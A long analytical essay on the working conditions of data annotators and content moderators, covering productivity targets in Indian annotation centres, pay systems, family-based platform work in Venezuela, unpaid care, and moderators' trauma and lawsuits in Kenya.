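In the 2022 fieldwork, clients influenced these numbers. Before a new kind of task began, annotators at the two centres tried it for about an hour and their managers proposed the average as a target, but work could start only once the client agreed. On one mapping project, the trial gave 50 tasks an hour, or 72 seconds each. The client expected 60 to 70, or at most a minute each. Other clients argued that the labels already delivered had improved their software, so the next batch should go faster.

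Managers found it hard to refuse targets or ask for lower ones because they were usually trying to win more work from the same client. One centre started with five people on a large company's project in 2012 and had more than 1,500 working for that company ten years later. The centre that served the shops without tills checked every task at its own expense, partly in the hope that the client would eventually pay for dedicated checkers. A senior manager at headquarters also objected that an hour's trial doesn't account for fatigue, because nobody keeps up the same pace when repeating a task all day.

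### What the counts leave out

Chandhiramowuli and colleagues argue that managers and clients in this industry assume "total countability", the idea that numbers can capture everything important about the work. They take the concept from Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who wrote about the faith in counting in American government. Managers and clients who assume this tend to overlook whatever isn't counted when they make decisions.

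In many projects, annotators entered their completed tasks in a shared spreadsheet every hour. One team lead told them they could go to lunch only if they had done 25 tasks an hour. Tasks for the shops without tills arrived unevenly, and for these the centre calculated each person's average handling time and coloured it red if it exceeded the agreed figure. Every correction by a checker went into a log under the name of the annotator who had made the mistake.

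All this fed into a performance score from 1 to 4, based partly on "goodwill". Goodwill meant following instructions, helping colleagues, adapting to changes and not asking for too much time off. An annotator who helped everyone but often took leave to care for a parent might get the same goodwill score as one who never took leave and helped nobody.

The spreadsheets credited each task to one person, but annotators often did tasks together. They would turn their screens towards a neighbour and ask whether a shopper was picking up an apple or putting it back. In one video, an adult came into a shop with three children, who ran between the aisles adding things to the basket while the adult took some out again. Three or four annotators each followed one child, then decided together whether the bill was right.

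Measuring accuracy could also discourage annotators from attempting hard cases. An annotator called Teju had to decide whether two products matched, but could not tell whether the first was a film or a video game. Her colleagues were not sure either, and one told her to skip it: "If our accuracy drops, they will call for a meeting and lecture us!" The client was paying people to match these products because software had failed to do it reliably, so the penalty for errors gave annotators a reason to avoid the cases where their judgement was most useful.

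There is a reasonable case for much of this counting. A team lead who saw a low hourly number could look for slow software or a confused annotator before the day was lost. When an annotation tool failed for three hours, the client could see from the daily report why so little had been done. The trial that produced 50 tasks an hour also gave managers a figure to defend when the client asked for 70. The study does not show how often annotators skipped hard tasks, and a client might prefer a skipped task to a guess. Its examples are a better argument against judging individuals by these numbers than against keeping them.

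### Matching products in Bangalore

*Match Made by Humans* (Chandhiramowuli and Chaudhuri, 2023), an earlier ethnography, shows why the work is tiring more clearly than a count of finished tasks, because one of the researchers did the job herself. Chandhiramowuli spent six weeks between March and May 2021 in the 30-person labelling team of a Bangalore start-up that compares prices across online shops, working remotely because of the pandemic. The two researchers also conducted 20 interviews.

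The labelling tool showed a product from one shop and a list of possible matches from another, and the labeller had to find the same product in the list. Chandhiramowuli received 20 practice products on her first day and matched none. The same trousers could be "Navy" on one site and "Dark Blue/Denim" on another. She later matched two watches that were identical except for the second hand, which was yellow on one and white on the other. A senior colleague found the mistake when he rechecked her work, as he did every evening.

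She had to look for something different in each type of product. Pictures were useful for clothes but not for soap, because a pack of three and a pack of six could have the same photograph. With earrings, she might have to count the stones. She could switch between all of these in one day, while the instructions also changed. She looked closely at a screen for at least six to eight hours a day, which strained her eyes for the first week or so. Even after she learned to avoid mistakes, she found it hard to keep up her speed day after day.

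The company expected at least 95 per cent accuracy and ranked the whole team by a monthly score for speed and errors. It marked the top three names in green and the bottom three in red, gave cash rewards to the top performers, and used the scores in deciding promotions. One labeller said the rankings motivated her. A team lead had noticed that the rankings also led people to work an hour or two longer on days with easy products and stop on time when the products were difficult, which improved their scores without making them better at the job.

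Senior people at the company nevertheless thought that almost anyone could match products. At its tenth-anniversary party, a founder praised the engineers who had built its software and did not mention the labelling team. The labellers had little recognition even though they were on the AI company's own payroll, where Tubaro and colleagues' argument about exclusion from the lead company would lead one to expect them to be better off. The study does not report wages, so it cannot show whether they were paid more than a contractor's staff.

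### Managers and software

On a platform, software can hand out tasks, score them and suspend an account without anyone explaining why. In an annotation office, a worker can ask a team lead, who has some freedom to decide. At the Indian centres, annotators could swap days off if a manager approved. One annotator in *Whose AI Dream?* suggested adding a magnifying-glass icon to a client's tool, and the client added it.

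The same hierarchy can also block annotators' suggestions. A client rejected a set of road images because the annotators had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction missing from the original instructions. One annotator pointed out that the distinction made no difference where a fence kept the car off the verge. His superiors dismissed this as laziness. Annotators usually had no direct contact with clients, who heard only about problems that nobody lower in the hierarchy could solve.

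Offices and platforms share some methods of control. Managers rely on handling times recorded by software, and one AI practitioner's company hid test items among ordinary tasks in the tool it gave to an annotation company. On-site work also allows physical surveillance, which *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* compares with conditions in a factory.

A large technology company in China spent years developing algorithms to divide up and manage annotation work, but gave up on replacing its managers' decisions with software. A project manager there said the company eventually found that local managers did the job more accurately and far more cheaply. This is one manager's opinion, but the company had good reason to want the software to work. Wu, Muldoon and Xia's *Global data empires* (2025) draws on fieldwork at 11 Chinese sites between July 2019 and January 2024, including 192 interviews.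 A researcher who worked with Xia describes the company's attempt in Sixth Tone's *Behind China's AI Boom Are Computer Rooms Full of Rural Workers*.

The local managers knew whose eyes were inflamed, whose child finished school early and who could work late. They used this knowledge to fit the work around people's lives, but also to choose who joined the high-output teams, and they usually gave simpler tasks to mothers with many duties at home. Software that has no data on a worker's family cannot adjust her work to suit them or put her at a disadvantage because of them.

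### Salaries and piece rates compared

The table compares how the two systems typically handle the same events, based on the Indian studies and the platform research described earlier.

| | Platform paying by the task | Salaried annotation office |
|---|---|---|
| The software fails for three hours | The worker earns nothing | The worker still gets a salary, and managers explain the delay to the client |
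| An image takes twice as long as expected | Hourly earnings fall | The target stays the same, and the worker may stay late without pay |
| A checker finds mistakes | The requester may refuse to pay | The worker corrects them next morning, outside the target |
| The worker gets faster | Pay rises, if there are enough tasks | The target may rise |
| Orders run out | Pay stops | The job may end with the project |

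A salary can be worse for annotators than a piece rate in one respect, because it need not rise when their targets do. Suppose an annotator earns $10 a day and her daily target rises from 30 images to 65. Her employer's labour cost falls from 33 cents an image to 15. At a fixed piece rate of 33 cents, she would have earned more than $21 for the 65 images. If she works 11 hours instead of nine to reach the new target, her salary per hour falls by 18 per cent.

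Some employers bring back part of the piece rate as a bonus, as companies in Madagascar did. The clearest evidence of how this works in Kenya comes from contracts. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) describes how five moderators used European data protection law to demand the records that two outsourcing companies, Sama and Teleperformance, held on them. The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025, and four of the five received a contract or appointment letter.

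The documents set working weeks of 45 to 48 hours and let the companies require longer hours, in Sama's case explicitly without extra pay. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20 per cent of monthly salary for meeting targets that the contracts did not specify. On one Teleperformance salary of 30,000 shillings a month (about $230), the maximum bonus would be 6,000 shillings. The moderators said they never saw their performance scores, and some said they met their targets but received no bonus. When there were too few staff, they had to stay until they cleared the queue, sometimes after the last public transport had left.

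Five people cannot represent the industry, and all five belong to a union that campaigns against these conditions. But the companies supplied the contracts, so the terms do not depend on anyone's memory. These moderators could not tell from their contracts what they had to do to earn the bonus, whereas platform workers know the price of a task before they accept it.

Employment still removes some serious problems. Besides their pensions and insurance, the Indian annotators had fixed salaries, leave and a company laptop, and they did not have to search for tasks. Several were proud of their contribution to AI, and one said he liked the job because he could do it "without any stress". Employment can also entitle workers to a minimum wage. The Buenos Aires company in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* paid its annotators the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour in June 2019. This was close to the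 median hourly pay on Mechanical Turk a few years earlier, but workers there had no legal minimum.

Job security is a weaker advantage. Managers told Wang and her co-authors that annotators typically stayed for 12 to 18 months. About a third of the annotators had lost a job during the pandemic, and one said companies dismissed people when a project ended. Employers often preferred new graduates because experienced annotators expected more money. But leaving a company did not always mean leaving annotation, since 13 of the 25 annotators had at least two years' experience. One manager said the annotators his company employed directly in the United States had stayed for more than three years, while those it hired through contractors kept changing. The short stays may therefore have more to do with contracting, or with the local labour market, than with annotation itself.

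Annotators typically became quality analysts after about six months, and 22 of the 25 had been promoted at least once. Only two had risen above senior quality analyst, because each company had many workers and very few managers. One annotator complained that her pay rose only when she was promoted, not from year to year. People who could not be promoted further were given higher targets the longer they stayed, without higher pay.

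Whether a salary relieves the pressure of piece work therefore depends largely on whether the employer pays for the extra time when an image takes longer than planned. It could do so by paying overtime or by counting corrections towards the target. The employer might not be able to afford either unless the client also accepted a slower pace. On the mapping project, the client wanted 60 to 70 tasks an hour after the annotators' own trial had produced 50.

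## Household, care and gender

Annotation companies hire individual workers and usually give them computers, whereas platforms deal with accounts and often cannot tell how many people use each one. In Venezuela, whole families sometimes worked through one account, while other relatives cooked, cleaned and looked after the children so that the data work could continue.

### One account, several workers

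In *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, Posada (2026) describes María and Rogelio, whom he interviewed in the summer of 2021. María had trained as an administrative technician and Rogelio was a computer science teacher. They had moved to Colombia to escape Venezuela's economic crisis, but returned after the pandemic ended her job in a nail salon and his as a street vendor. A friend told them about two platforms, Hive and Remotasks. Setting up an account took a lot of effort, so the parents looked for other income first, and their 13-year-old son tried the work. He labelled cars, signs and buildings on an old laptop from a government programme for schoolchildren, and eventually earned 18 cents. Rogelio made just over $2 on his first day.

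Soon the whole family was working, and the children did much of the work because the pandemic had closed their schools. The children labelled road images, María identified supermarket products and Rogelio labelled goods in warehouses. The family then found a better-paid task, labelling objects in flats filmed at ground level, and on their best day, in December 2020, they earned $20. By the time Posada spoke to them, they were no longer earning the $5 a week they needed to withdraw money from Hive.

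*Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work* (Posada, 2022) quotes at length an interview in which María explained how her family divided the day's work. She and Rogelio had four children, two of them adults, and all but the youngest worked, using two computers. The parents worked "full time". María did not want her children working all day. "They just fill in," she said. The children took over when one of their parents felt ill or sore from sitting, and again at noon while the parents cooked lunch.

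Families worked like this because computers were scarce, tasks could arrive at any hour, and a second person could use the machine while the first slept. Verified accounts could also be hard to get. Roberto, a Black worker, waited a month for a payment service to match his selfie with his identity card, while moderators threatened to close unverified accounts. Posada connects the delay with the lower accuracy of face recognition on darker skin. Some people sold accounts, and one seller offered ten for $100. News of the work also spread through families and friends. Equal Times' *Venezuelan microworkers in the shadows of production and the public sphere* cites a survey in which 41 per cent of platform workers in Venezuela had heard about the work from people they knew, compared with 18 per cent across Latin America.

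Shared accounts make earnings statistics harder to interpret. The Venezuelans whom Tubaro and colleagues surveyed earned an average of $70 a month from data work, but someone whose children took over at lunchtime may have reported the family's earnings as their own. María and Rogelio's best day came to $4 each if five people contributed. Posada found families sharing one account and individuals with several, and he suspects that even the platforms do not know how many workers they have.

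### The unpaid work behind the paid work

Feminist scholars use the term reproductive labour for the work of keeping people fed, clean, healthy and rested, nursing them when they are sick, and having and raising children who will one day work themselves. Women do most of this work, and most of it is unpaid.

All 38 workers Posada interviewed between February and August 2021 lived with relatives. In most of these households, women who did no platform work handled most of the domestic work. Wilmar's mother-in-law looked after the house, cooked all three meals and bathed his children from Monday to Friday. Eduardo's wife did the laundry, she and his mother did most of the cooking, and his aunt cleaned. Eduardo bought the groceries on his days off and sometimes made lunch.

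Olivia, who worked on two platforms, had done most of the cooking, cleaning and shopping in her father's house because she was the eldest daughter. When she caught malaria, she moved in with her aunt, who nursed her through six months of treatment, and she then decided to stay. Her aunt did most of the housework and knew that Olivia was usually busy online, so the move made Olivia's life easier but added to her aunt's work.

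Women made up 36 per cent of the Venezuelan platform workers in the survey by Tubaro and colleagues, which suggests that most data workers there are men. But the survey was not designed to count people who support this work without logging in themselves, such as Wilmar's mother-in-law, who made his working day possible.

Neighbours helped too, mainly with water. Where Lucas lived, each block had a well, and the families chose a neighbour to run the pump every morning. If someone forgot to open their well, the neighbour shouted to them so the water wouldn't go to waste.

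Posada concludes that AI production depends partly on this kind of support. Any job would depend on wells and meals in the same way, and he accepts that many of these arrangements have no special connection with data work. The argument is stronger for costs that an employer would normally share. The workers supplied their own computers and lost income when the power failed. Only two of the 38 had health insurance through their own job or a close relative's. The platforms paid no taxes in Venezuela, so they contributed nothing to the public electricity and water supplies that their workers relied on.

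An office job would have shifted some of these costs to the employer. It would not have bathed Wilmar's children.

### Platform extractivism and ordinary outsourcing

Extractivism is a term from Latin American scholarship for economies that take oil, metals or crops from poorer regions to benefit richer ones and leave the damage behind. Posada (2026) applies the idea to data work in *Platform Extractivism*. Under platform extractivism, platforms profit from people whom a crisis has left with few choices, and leave most of the risks with those people and their families.

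Posada describes this as a cycle in his contribution to *Digital Labor desde Latin America* (Grohmann, Hidalgo Cordero and colleagues, 2025), a set of conference papers. A platform attracts workers with easy sign-up and good pay, and they bring in friends and relatives. Once the platform has enough workers, it cuts pay. People with alternatives leave, and the rest carry on for less. The platform then grows in another country.

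His main example is Cecilia, a Venezuelan medical student whose mother, uncle and cousin had lost their jobs or gone on leave during the pandemic. She and her family made up to $60 a week when the platform offered hourly pay and bonuses. After Christmas the platform ended hourly pay, saying that people had logged hours they had not worked. Workers replied that it had recorded fewer hours than they had worked. The family's income fell below $50 a week, and Cecilia eventually found other work.

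Posada also analysed web traffic to 14 platforms. Visits to the main ones peaked in the Philippines in 2018 and in Venezuela in 2021, and later rose and fell in Kenya. This fits the cycle but is weak evidence for the cause, because traffic figures do not measure earnings, and visits from Venezuela would probably have fallen anyway as pandemic restrictions eased and local jobs returned. Posada says the analysis covers 2017–2020, so the later peaks must come from other data.

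Remotasks' hourly pay scheme cannot explain how data work first took hold in Venezuela either. The scheme began in March 2020, but Posada recalled in an interview that a colleague had noticed heavy Venezuelan traffic by about 2019 (Hendrix, 2026, *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*). The economic crisis seems to have been enough to bring the earliest workers into data work.

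Ordinary outsourcing companies also hire cheap labour in poor countries for clients in rich ones. The Buenos Aires company that Miceli and Posada studied recruited from slums and served foreign clients, so poverty and distance cannot explain why platforms are extractive. The clearest differences are in who covers the expenses of the work and how easily the firm can stop paying. The Argentine company provided an office and the legal minimum wage, and it could not cut an annotator's pay to 18 cents when a task became less profitable. On Hive, María and Rogelio had to supply the computer and electricity themselves and bear the risk of weeks without work.

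The idea of depletion is harder to apply here, because extracted oil is gone for good, while Cecilia stopped labelling and did something else. Tubaro and colleagues make the best case for a lasting loss. They describe a "virtual brain drain" in which Venezuelan engineers and scientists spend their time on low-paid tasks for foreign clients instead of contributing to the local economy. How much the country loses depends on what these workers would otherwise be doing. Rogelio, for example, was a trained teacher, but he had last been selling things in the street.

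Reporting from the Pulitzer Center describes a similar pattern of platforms cutting pay or ending programmes in Venezuela and then looking for cheaper workers elsewhere. It quotes Posada, so it is not entirely independent evidence. Together, the accounts make a good case that platforms benefited from people's dependence and passed costs on to their households, but they do not establish that the platforms planned to make people dependent before cutting their pay.

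### Flexibility with children in the house

Some workers stayed after the pay cuts because they were caring for someone at home. Others stayed because they were too ill to work outside the house or because the crisis had ruined their former jobs. Care duties weaken a worker's bargaining position, because a mother who cannot take an office job cannot credibly threaten to leave for one.

Workers can only work when tasks are available, although platforms advertise that people can work whenever they like. On two of the three platforms in Posada's interviews, the system assigned the tasks, which could appear in the early morning and disappear soon afterwards. Tasks also vary in length, from images that need one click to complex ones that can take about an hour to mark out in full and pay more. A parent with three separate half-hours between meals and baths could not finish an hour-long image in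 one sitting, so she would have to choose small tasks or work after the children were asleep.

This effect is consistent with what Tubaro and colleagues concluded in Venezuela, though nobody has measured it there. They concluded that the workers who kept up were those with the time and skills to deal with technical obstacles, and that women with care duties typically fell behind.

Working at home can also expose children to what appears on the screen. Alcides, another of Posada's interviewees, avoided classifying pornographic images because he had young siblings, and his family had sometimes hidden the computers from them.

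In Brazil, Rafael Grohmann interviewed Marcela, aged 31, who in 2020 was unemployed and caring for a child. She found work on click farms, which paid her less than a cent each time she liked or followed a social media account. Click farms inflate accounts' popularity rather than train models, so this is not strictly data work, but the piece rates and the problem of finding time are much the same. Marcela told Grohmann she could not be online all day because "I have a child to take care of and a house to clean". She borrowed her mother's phone to work on two phones at once.

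Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, calls the gap between advertised flexibility and workers' experience a "flexibility paradox". She describes a mother of two in Caracas who logs on to Remotasks at 4 a.m., finds the tasks gone if she is 15 minutes late, and checks again throughout the day while caring for her child and her own mother. The triple burden is unpaid care, an insecure income and the unpredictability of platform work.

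Mushro surveyed 30 annotators in Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela between May and August 2025. The women's most common complaints were low pay and a lack of benefits, followed by infrequent work, difficulty managing time, anxiety and long hours of sitting. Respondents gave financial independence as their main reason for doing the work. Several women reported no gender discrimination. Mushro responds that workers may not notice an unequal division of labour. This is reasonable, but she reports no comparison of men's and women's hours of care and paid work, which she would need to show that the division was unequal.

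Mushro reports that 68.8 per cent of survey respondents were women. With 30 or fewer people, only 11 out of 16 gives that figure, so nearly half the sample probably left the question blank. Her figure of $2.40 an hour for Venezuela's minimum wage looks like a monthly amount, since in 2021 the minimum was a dollar or two a month. Mushro is affiliated with Sapien AI, a data company, and relies on its figures for some of her claims about who does which tasks, though her call for stricter regulation does not obviously serve the company's interests. The survey is useful as a list of problems some women have, but it cannot show how common they are.

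### Women in office jobs

The two Indian centres where Chandhiramowuli observed annotators in 2022 were in semi-rural towns. *Unpacking data annotation work practices and workarounds* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that both centres actively hired people who were the first in their families to do office work, particularly women. The hiring was meant to support women's financial independence and help them build careers in technology.

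The women gained office jobs in a field where no one else in their families had worked. But the clients' priorities determined their schedules, their time off and the tools they used. The night shift was the largest one for the client with cashierless shops. A mother who worked it would get home at about the time her children woke up, and asking for too much time off to look after them could lower her performance score. The company hired women to make them more independent, but it could give them suitable hours only as far as its clients allowed.

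Mushro cites research that found many women annotators in India had to hand their income to their husbands.

Office work may also suit women better before they have children. That could be why the young unmarried women at some of the Cairo companies left within a few years, though low pay could explain their leaving just as well as marriage could.

Data work at home may be the only paid work available to a woman with nobody to look after her children. It gives her more choice if she can interrupt tasks to deal with a child and can afford to refuse the worst-paid ones. But it mainly lengthens her day if she has to watch the screen from 4 a.m. and still do all the housework. An office job can offer her more, provided the hours are regular, someone shares the care and she keeps her wages. She is likely to lose sleep if she works the night shift and has the same chores to do in the morning.

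Both arrangements may also shift household work to another woman. When Wilmar's mother-in-law took over running the house, the family gained an income, but she took on a week of unpaid work. To find out whether a household is better off, a researcher would need to talk to the account holder and also ask the woman who took over the household work how she spent the day.

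## Strain, disturbing material and mental health

The harms of data work are clearer when separated into four kinds: physical strain and irregular hours, isolation and insecurity, exposure to violent or sexual material, and distress about what the work is for. Many workers suffer several at once. A mother who checks shoppers' bills on a night shift loses sleep, and a content moderator on the same shift may also have to watch footage of a killing. The remedies differ, since a counsellor can't fix a bad chair or an expired work permit. Reports on data work often treat these harms as one problem. GIZ, for example, goes in a single sentence from low pay and unpaid work to "mental trauma from exposure to disturbing content".

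### Sore backs and lost sleep

Data labelling can cause physical strain even when the material is not disturbing. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labellers Association, has labelled images since 2018. He described annotators with back and eyesight problems, and working days of up to 20 hours, in an AFP report published by Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues heard similar complaints from African content moderators, along with reports of hearing damage and insomnia, in *Beyond Content Exposure* (2026). In or around 2025, they surveyed 134 moderators online and interviewed 15 of them. Nearly all had worked on Facebook, Instagram or TikTok through outsourcing companies.

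*Content moderation* (Gebrekidan, 2024) draws on the author's own experience of reviewing Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, from March 2021 until the mass layoffs of January 2023, and on her later interviews with more than 15 former colleagues for the Data Workers' Inquiry. One of them, Ava Theodore, got up at 5 a.m. to log in at 7. She had to review posts for eight hours and had one further hour for breakfast, lunch and the toilet.

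Another worker, Lethabo Lubanzi, worked nights for two years because the office was quieter, and he blames lost sleep for his panic attacks. He also spent those nights watching horrific videos, so it is unclear from his account whether the lost sleep, the videos or both caused the attacks.

### Far from home on an expired permit

Moderators need to know the languages of the posts they review, so outsourcing companies in Kenya recruit from much of Africa. Moderators told Abdelkadir and colleagues that they had arrived on permits much shorter than their contracts, and that the longer permits they expected never came. Badru, who moderated TikTok, said of seeing a police officer, "my heart will fail," because an officer who stopped him would want either his papers or money. His employer owed its migrant staff a paid trip home each year, but without a valid permit they could hardly take it.

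Shuman, another TikTok moderator, spoke of a Nigerian colleague who had wanted for some time to go home, could not because of her permit, and died. The researchers describe her death as a suicide, though Shuman does not give a cause in the words they quote.

Non-disclosure agreements and shame kept moderators from explaining their work to friends and family. Zeyneb, a former TikTok moderator, said people would judge her for watching such videos even if it was her job. Some moderators learned only two days before their contracts ended that the company would not renew them. Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025) adds that data workers' contracts do not always include sick leave, and that those who have it often fear losing their jobs if they take it. A migrant who labels harmless material, such as images of road signs, could have all of these worries too.

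### Violent and sexual material

Sarah Roberts's *Behind the Screen* (2019) is the founding ethnography of content moderation. Roberts interviewed moderators from Silicon Valley to the Philippines during the 2010s, when few users knew that anyone did this work for a living. She examined the job's emotional toll and the secrecy around it. She called the work "commercial content moderation", which distinguishes paid reviewers from the volunteers who moderate online forums.

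Gebrekidan also found serious psychological harm among moderators in Nairobi. They had 50 seconds to review each post, which allows 576 posts in eight hours. In three weeks of training, they had seen much milder material than the job involved. Sokoro Thabiti, who had expected to work in a call centre, became afraid of long road journeys after reviewing hundreds of videos of crashes. He had been in three road accidents himself, so the videos may have worsened an existing fear. Ajab Gatoni imagined her own child when she had to review footage of child abuse.

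War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020 and lasted until November 2022. Four months into the war, Sama hired its first eight speakers of Tigrinya, the region's main language. They reviewed footage of massacres while the region's phone lines were down and they did not know whether their relatives were alive. Sama put them in the same team as speakers of Amharic, many of whom sympathised with the other side. The team met every two weeks to settle disagreements about particular posts, but these meetings became arguments about the war that managers could not resolve.

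AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* reports testimony that moderators lost pay for missing their targets even when the material was complex and unclear.

### Where moderation and annotation overlap

A moderator decides what happens to a post and an annotator labels an example for a model, but a single decision can do both. Gebrekidan reports that Facebook used the Ethiopian team's decisions to train its automatic moderation, because the software could not yet recognise hate speech in the team's languages. Abdelkadir and colleagues note that Sama's workers in Kenya also labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, as part of safety screening for ChatGPT. These workers read much the same material as a moderator would, although their labels did not decide what happened to any user's post.

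Kanyugi, whose work has even less to do with social media, described annotators who "zoom into the wounds of dead people" to outline them for an AI system. Moderators see many more images in a day, but an annotator may have to study one wound closely enough to trace its edge, and neither task is obviously worse. Blurring, a common protection for moderators, would make the annotator's task impossible. It is not much use to moderators either, since Zeyneb said greyed-out images made her miss violations and lowered her accuracy score.

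Some workers have to produce disturbing material themselves. In American lawsuits against Scale AI, workers say they had to talk to a chatbot about how to poison or murder someone. Scale AI told AFP that it always warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop at any time, and provides mental-health resources and an anonymous hotline. Kanyugi said that annotators of crime-scene images had received no mental-health support. A rule that protected only "content moderators" would not cover these people, so it makes more sense to base protection on what workers have to look at or write, and for how long.

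### Footage from smart glasses

In 2026 two Swedish newspapers and the journalist Naipanoi Lepapa reported that Sama's annotators in Nairobi were labelling recordings from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. According to HapaKenya, the recordings included people in bathrooms and in intimate moments, pornography, bank cards, and conversations about crime. Kenya's data protection office confirmed on 31 March that it was investigating. On 16 April Sama announced 1,108 redundancies, saying that Meta had ended a major contract. HapaKenya suggests that Meta was retreating from the investigation. The timing is consistent with this, but Sama attributed the job losses to changes in its clients' programmes.

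Thirty former workers have since sued. One of them, known in court as MAE, says that every item on his screen on his first day was sexual, which was not in his job description. He says that a later project, "live AI", showed him bombings, gunfights and a strangling in real time. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, also describes work schedules that the plaintiffs filed. According to these, the working day grew from seven hours to nearly eight and a half in January 2026, and the break shrank from 46 minutes to 30. A court has yet to test the allegations, though those about working hours are supported by the filed schedules.

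The glasses case also involves distress about the purpose of the work. Someone who labels a stranger's visit to the bathroom may see nothing violent and still feel that they are spying. MAE's statement refers to a request to suspend "the illegalities", which suggests that some workers objected to the project itself as well as to particular images. Moderators, by contrast, can tell themselves that they protect other people. Nathan, a former Facebook moderator, thought he would find it easier to open up to his mother if the public knew that moderators protect people.

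Other evidence of this kind of distress is thin. Some Venezuelans worried about where their selfies would end up, as described earlier. The Data Workers' Inquiry includes reports on workers who supplied intimate conversation or pictures of their feet. Tubaro and colleagues found that companies in Madagascar updated maps for military use, but that finding is not evidence of how the annotators felt about it.

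### What counselling was on offer

Sama provided counsellors, group sessions and a 20-minute "wellness break" twice a week, which it later cut to once a week. Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed 15 moderators who had similar programmes, some of them at other companies, and all 15 found the programmes unhelpful.

Their most common reason was a lack of confidentiality. Shuman said that whatever he told a counsellor would reach managers and colleagues. Jandyose Mukasa, one of Gebrekidan's interviewees, believed the company had hired the counsellors to spy. Neither study interviewed counsellors, so the only evidence of leaks is the moderators' accounts, but people who expect a leak will keep quiet even if none happens.

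Moderators also doubted the counsellors' training. Kidan, who moderated TikTok, said that one counsellor asked about her plans for the future when she was "in pain right now", and that another made her imagine a distressing image again. In some established trauma treatments, patients do revisit the memory, but with a trained therapist and over a planned course of sessions.

Counselling time was also short. Tanisha, another TikTok moderator, calculated that two counsellors holding 20-minute sessions could see 42 people a day, out of more than 200 on her shift. At best, each person could have one session every five working days, so a moderator who broke down might have to wait. Counsellors also could not resolve problems with permits or pay, and some who raised moderators' complaints with senior managers saw no change.

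Support mostly ended with the job. When Pauline went home to South Africa, the company gave her a Kenyan telephone number that she could not afford to call. Current staff had medical cover of roughly 50,000 shillings (about $390), according to court papers described in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026).

Meta told AFP that it required its contractors to make psychological support available around the clock, eNCA reported. In court, Meta, Sama and Majorel, which took over the Facebook contract from Sama, say that professionals at the workplace looked after moderators' mental health. Both sides could be right about the facts, since a contractor can employ counsellors whom moderators don't trust. Abdelkadir and colleagues cite a survey by Spence and DeMarco (2025) in which 61 per cent of moderators at an Asian outsourcing company said the counselling service made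 them feel valued or heard. Abdelkadir and colleagues' own interviewees wanted therapists from outside the company and six to 12 months of support after leaving.

### Interviews and clinical evidence

Interviews can establish what moderators saw, what help they were offered and why they stopped using it, but not how common an illness is or how much of it the job caused. Arsema Araya, for example, fled air strikes in Tigray and arrived in Nairobi with nightmares and the sound of jets in her head. She applied to Sama two weeks later. Her history makes it harder to say what the job did to her, though it was also a good reason for her employer to take more care.

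Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, examined more than 140 former moderators in Kenya for their lawsuit. Odongo reports that 81 per cent had severe or extremely severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Kanyanya examined them about a year after they had stopped moderating, according to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*. He concluded that the work was the main cause. A psychiatrist's examination is better evidence of illness than a questionnaire, but everyone he examined was suing, and the reports mention no comparison group and no assessment from before the moderators took the job.

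The best comparative data come from the survey by Abdelkadir and colleagues. It measured distress with ten questions about the past week, each scored from 0 to 4, for a maximum of 40. A score above 20 indicates moderate-to-severe distress, and 25 or more is severe. A separate well-being scale runs from 7 to 35, and higher scores are better.

| Group | Average distress | Average well-being |
|---|---|---|
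| 160 moderators in Asia, Europe and the Americas (Spence and DeMarco) | 10.7 | 22.7 |
| All 134 African moderators | 21.9 | 19.8 |
| 44 current TikTok moderators in Africa | 17.2 | 21.9 |
| 34 former TikTok moderators in Africa | 21.1 | 19.9 |
| 49 former Meta moderators in Africa | 25.9 | 18.4 |

African moderators' average distress was twice that of moderators elsewhere, but 83 of the 134 had already left the job, while the comparison survey included people still working for an outsourcing company. Current TikTok moderators, who make a fairer comparison, still scored 6.5 points higher on distress, though their well-being was nearly the same. The researchers recruited through moderators' own groups, including union groups, which may have attracted people who were doing badly. They also give the share of TikTok moderators with at least moderate-to-severe distress as 47 per cent, which is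 the figure for former moderators only. Their counts for current and former TikTok moderators together give 38 per cent.

Former moderators may be worse off because the harm lasts or emerges later, as several said in interviews. People who are already unwell may also be more likely to leave. Former moderators with another job scored about four points lower on distress than those without one, so unemployment matters too. Moderators at the top of a seven-step scale for frequency of exposure to disturbing posts scored about 5.4 points higher on distress than those at the bottom. The analysis did not include permits, pay or the quality of counselling, so the evidence that these made moderators ill comes mainly from their own accounts.

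A stronger study would assess people before they start, follow them for several years and compare them with similar workers who see nothing disturbing. Sama's site in Nairobi would have suited such a study well. Gebrekidan describes about 200 Facebook moderators in one building and some 1,500 annotators in another, all working for the same employer in the same city.

### The Kenyan lawsuits in late 2026

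Daniel Motaung, a South African whom Sama dismissed after he tried to organise a strike, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022, alleging deceptive hiring, poor pay and inadequate mental-health care. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. About 185 other moderators brought a second case after the 2023 layoffs, over their dismissal and working conditions. They are seeking $1.6 billion, according to TechCabal's *Meta's ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya*.

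Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not try it because it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The employment court disagreed in 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases in September 2024. According to the legal blog Conflict of Laws, a judge in the group's case ordered Meta to provide psychiatric care and called it the "true employer", partly because moderators worked in Facebook's software. Meta and the moderators agreed to mediation in August 2023, but the talks stalled that October. In February 2026 the employment court postponed a ruling in both cases, delaying a trial, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports.

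The smart-glasses plaintiffs, whose case reached the press in August 2026, also want the court to declare their non-disclosure agreements void. The amount they are claiming is unclear. Muthoni reports 3.6 billion shillings in total and 100 million for each worker, but 30 workers at that rate would receive 3 billion. Odongo also gives a total of 3.6 billion, but for a group of almost 190.

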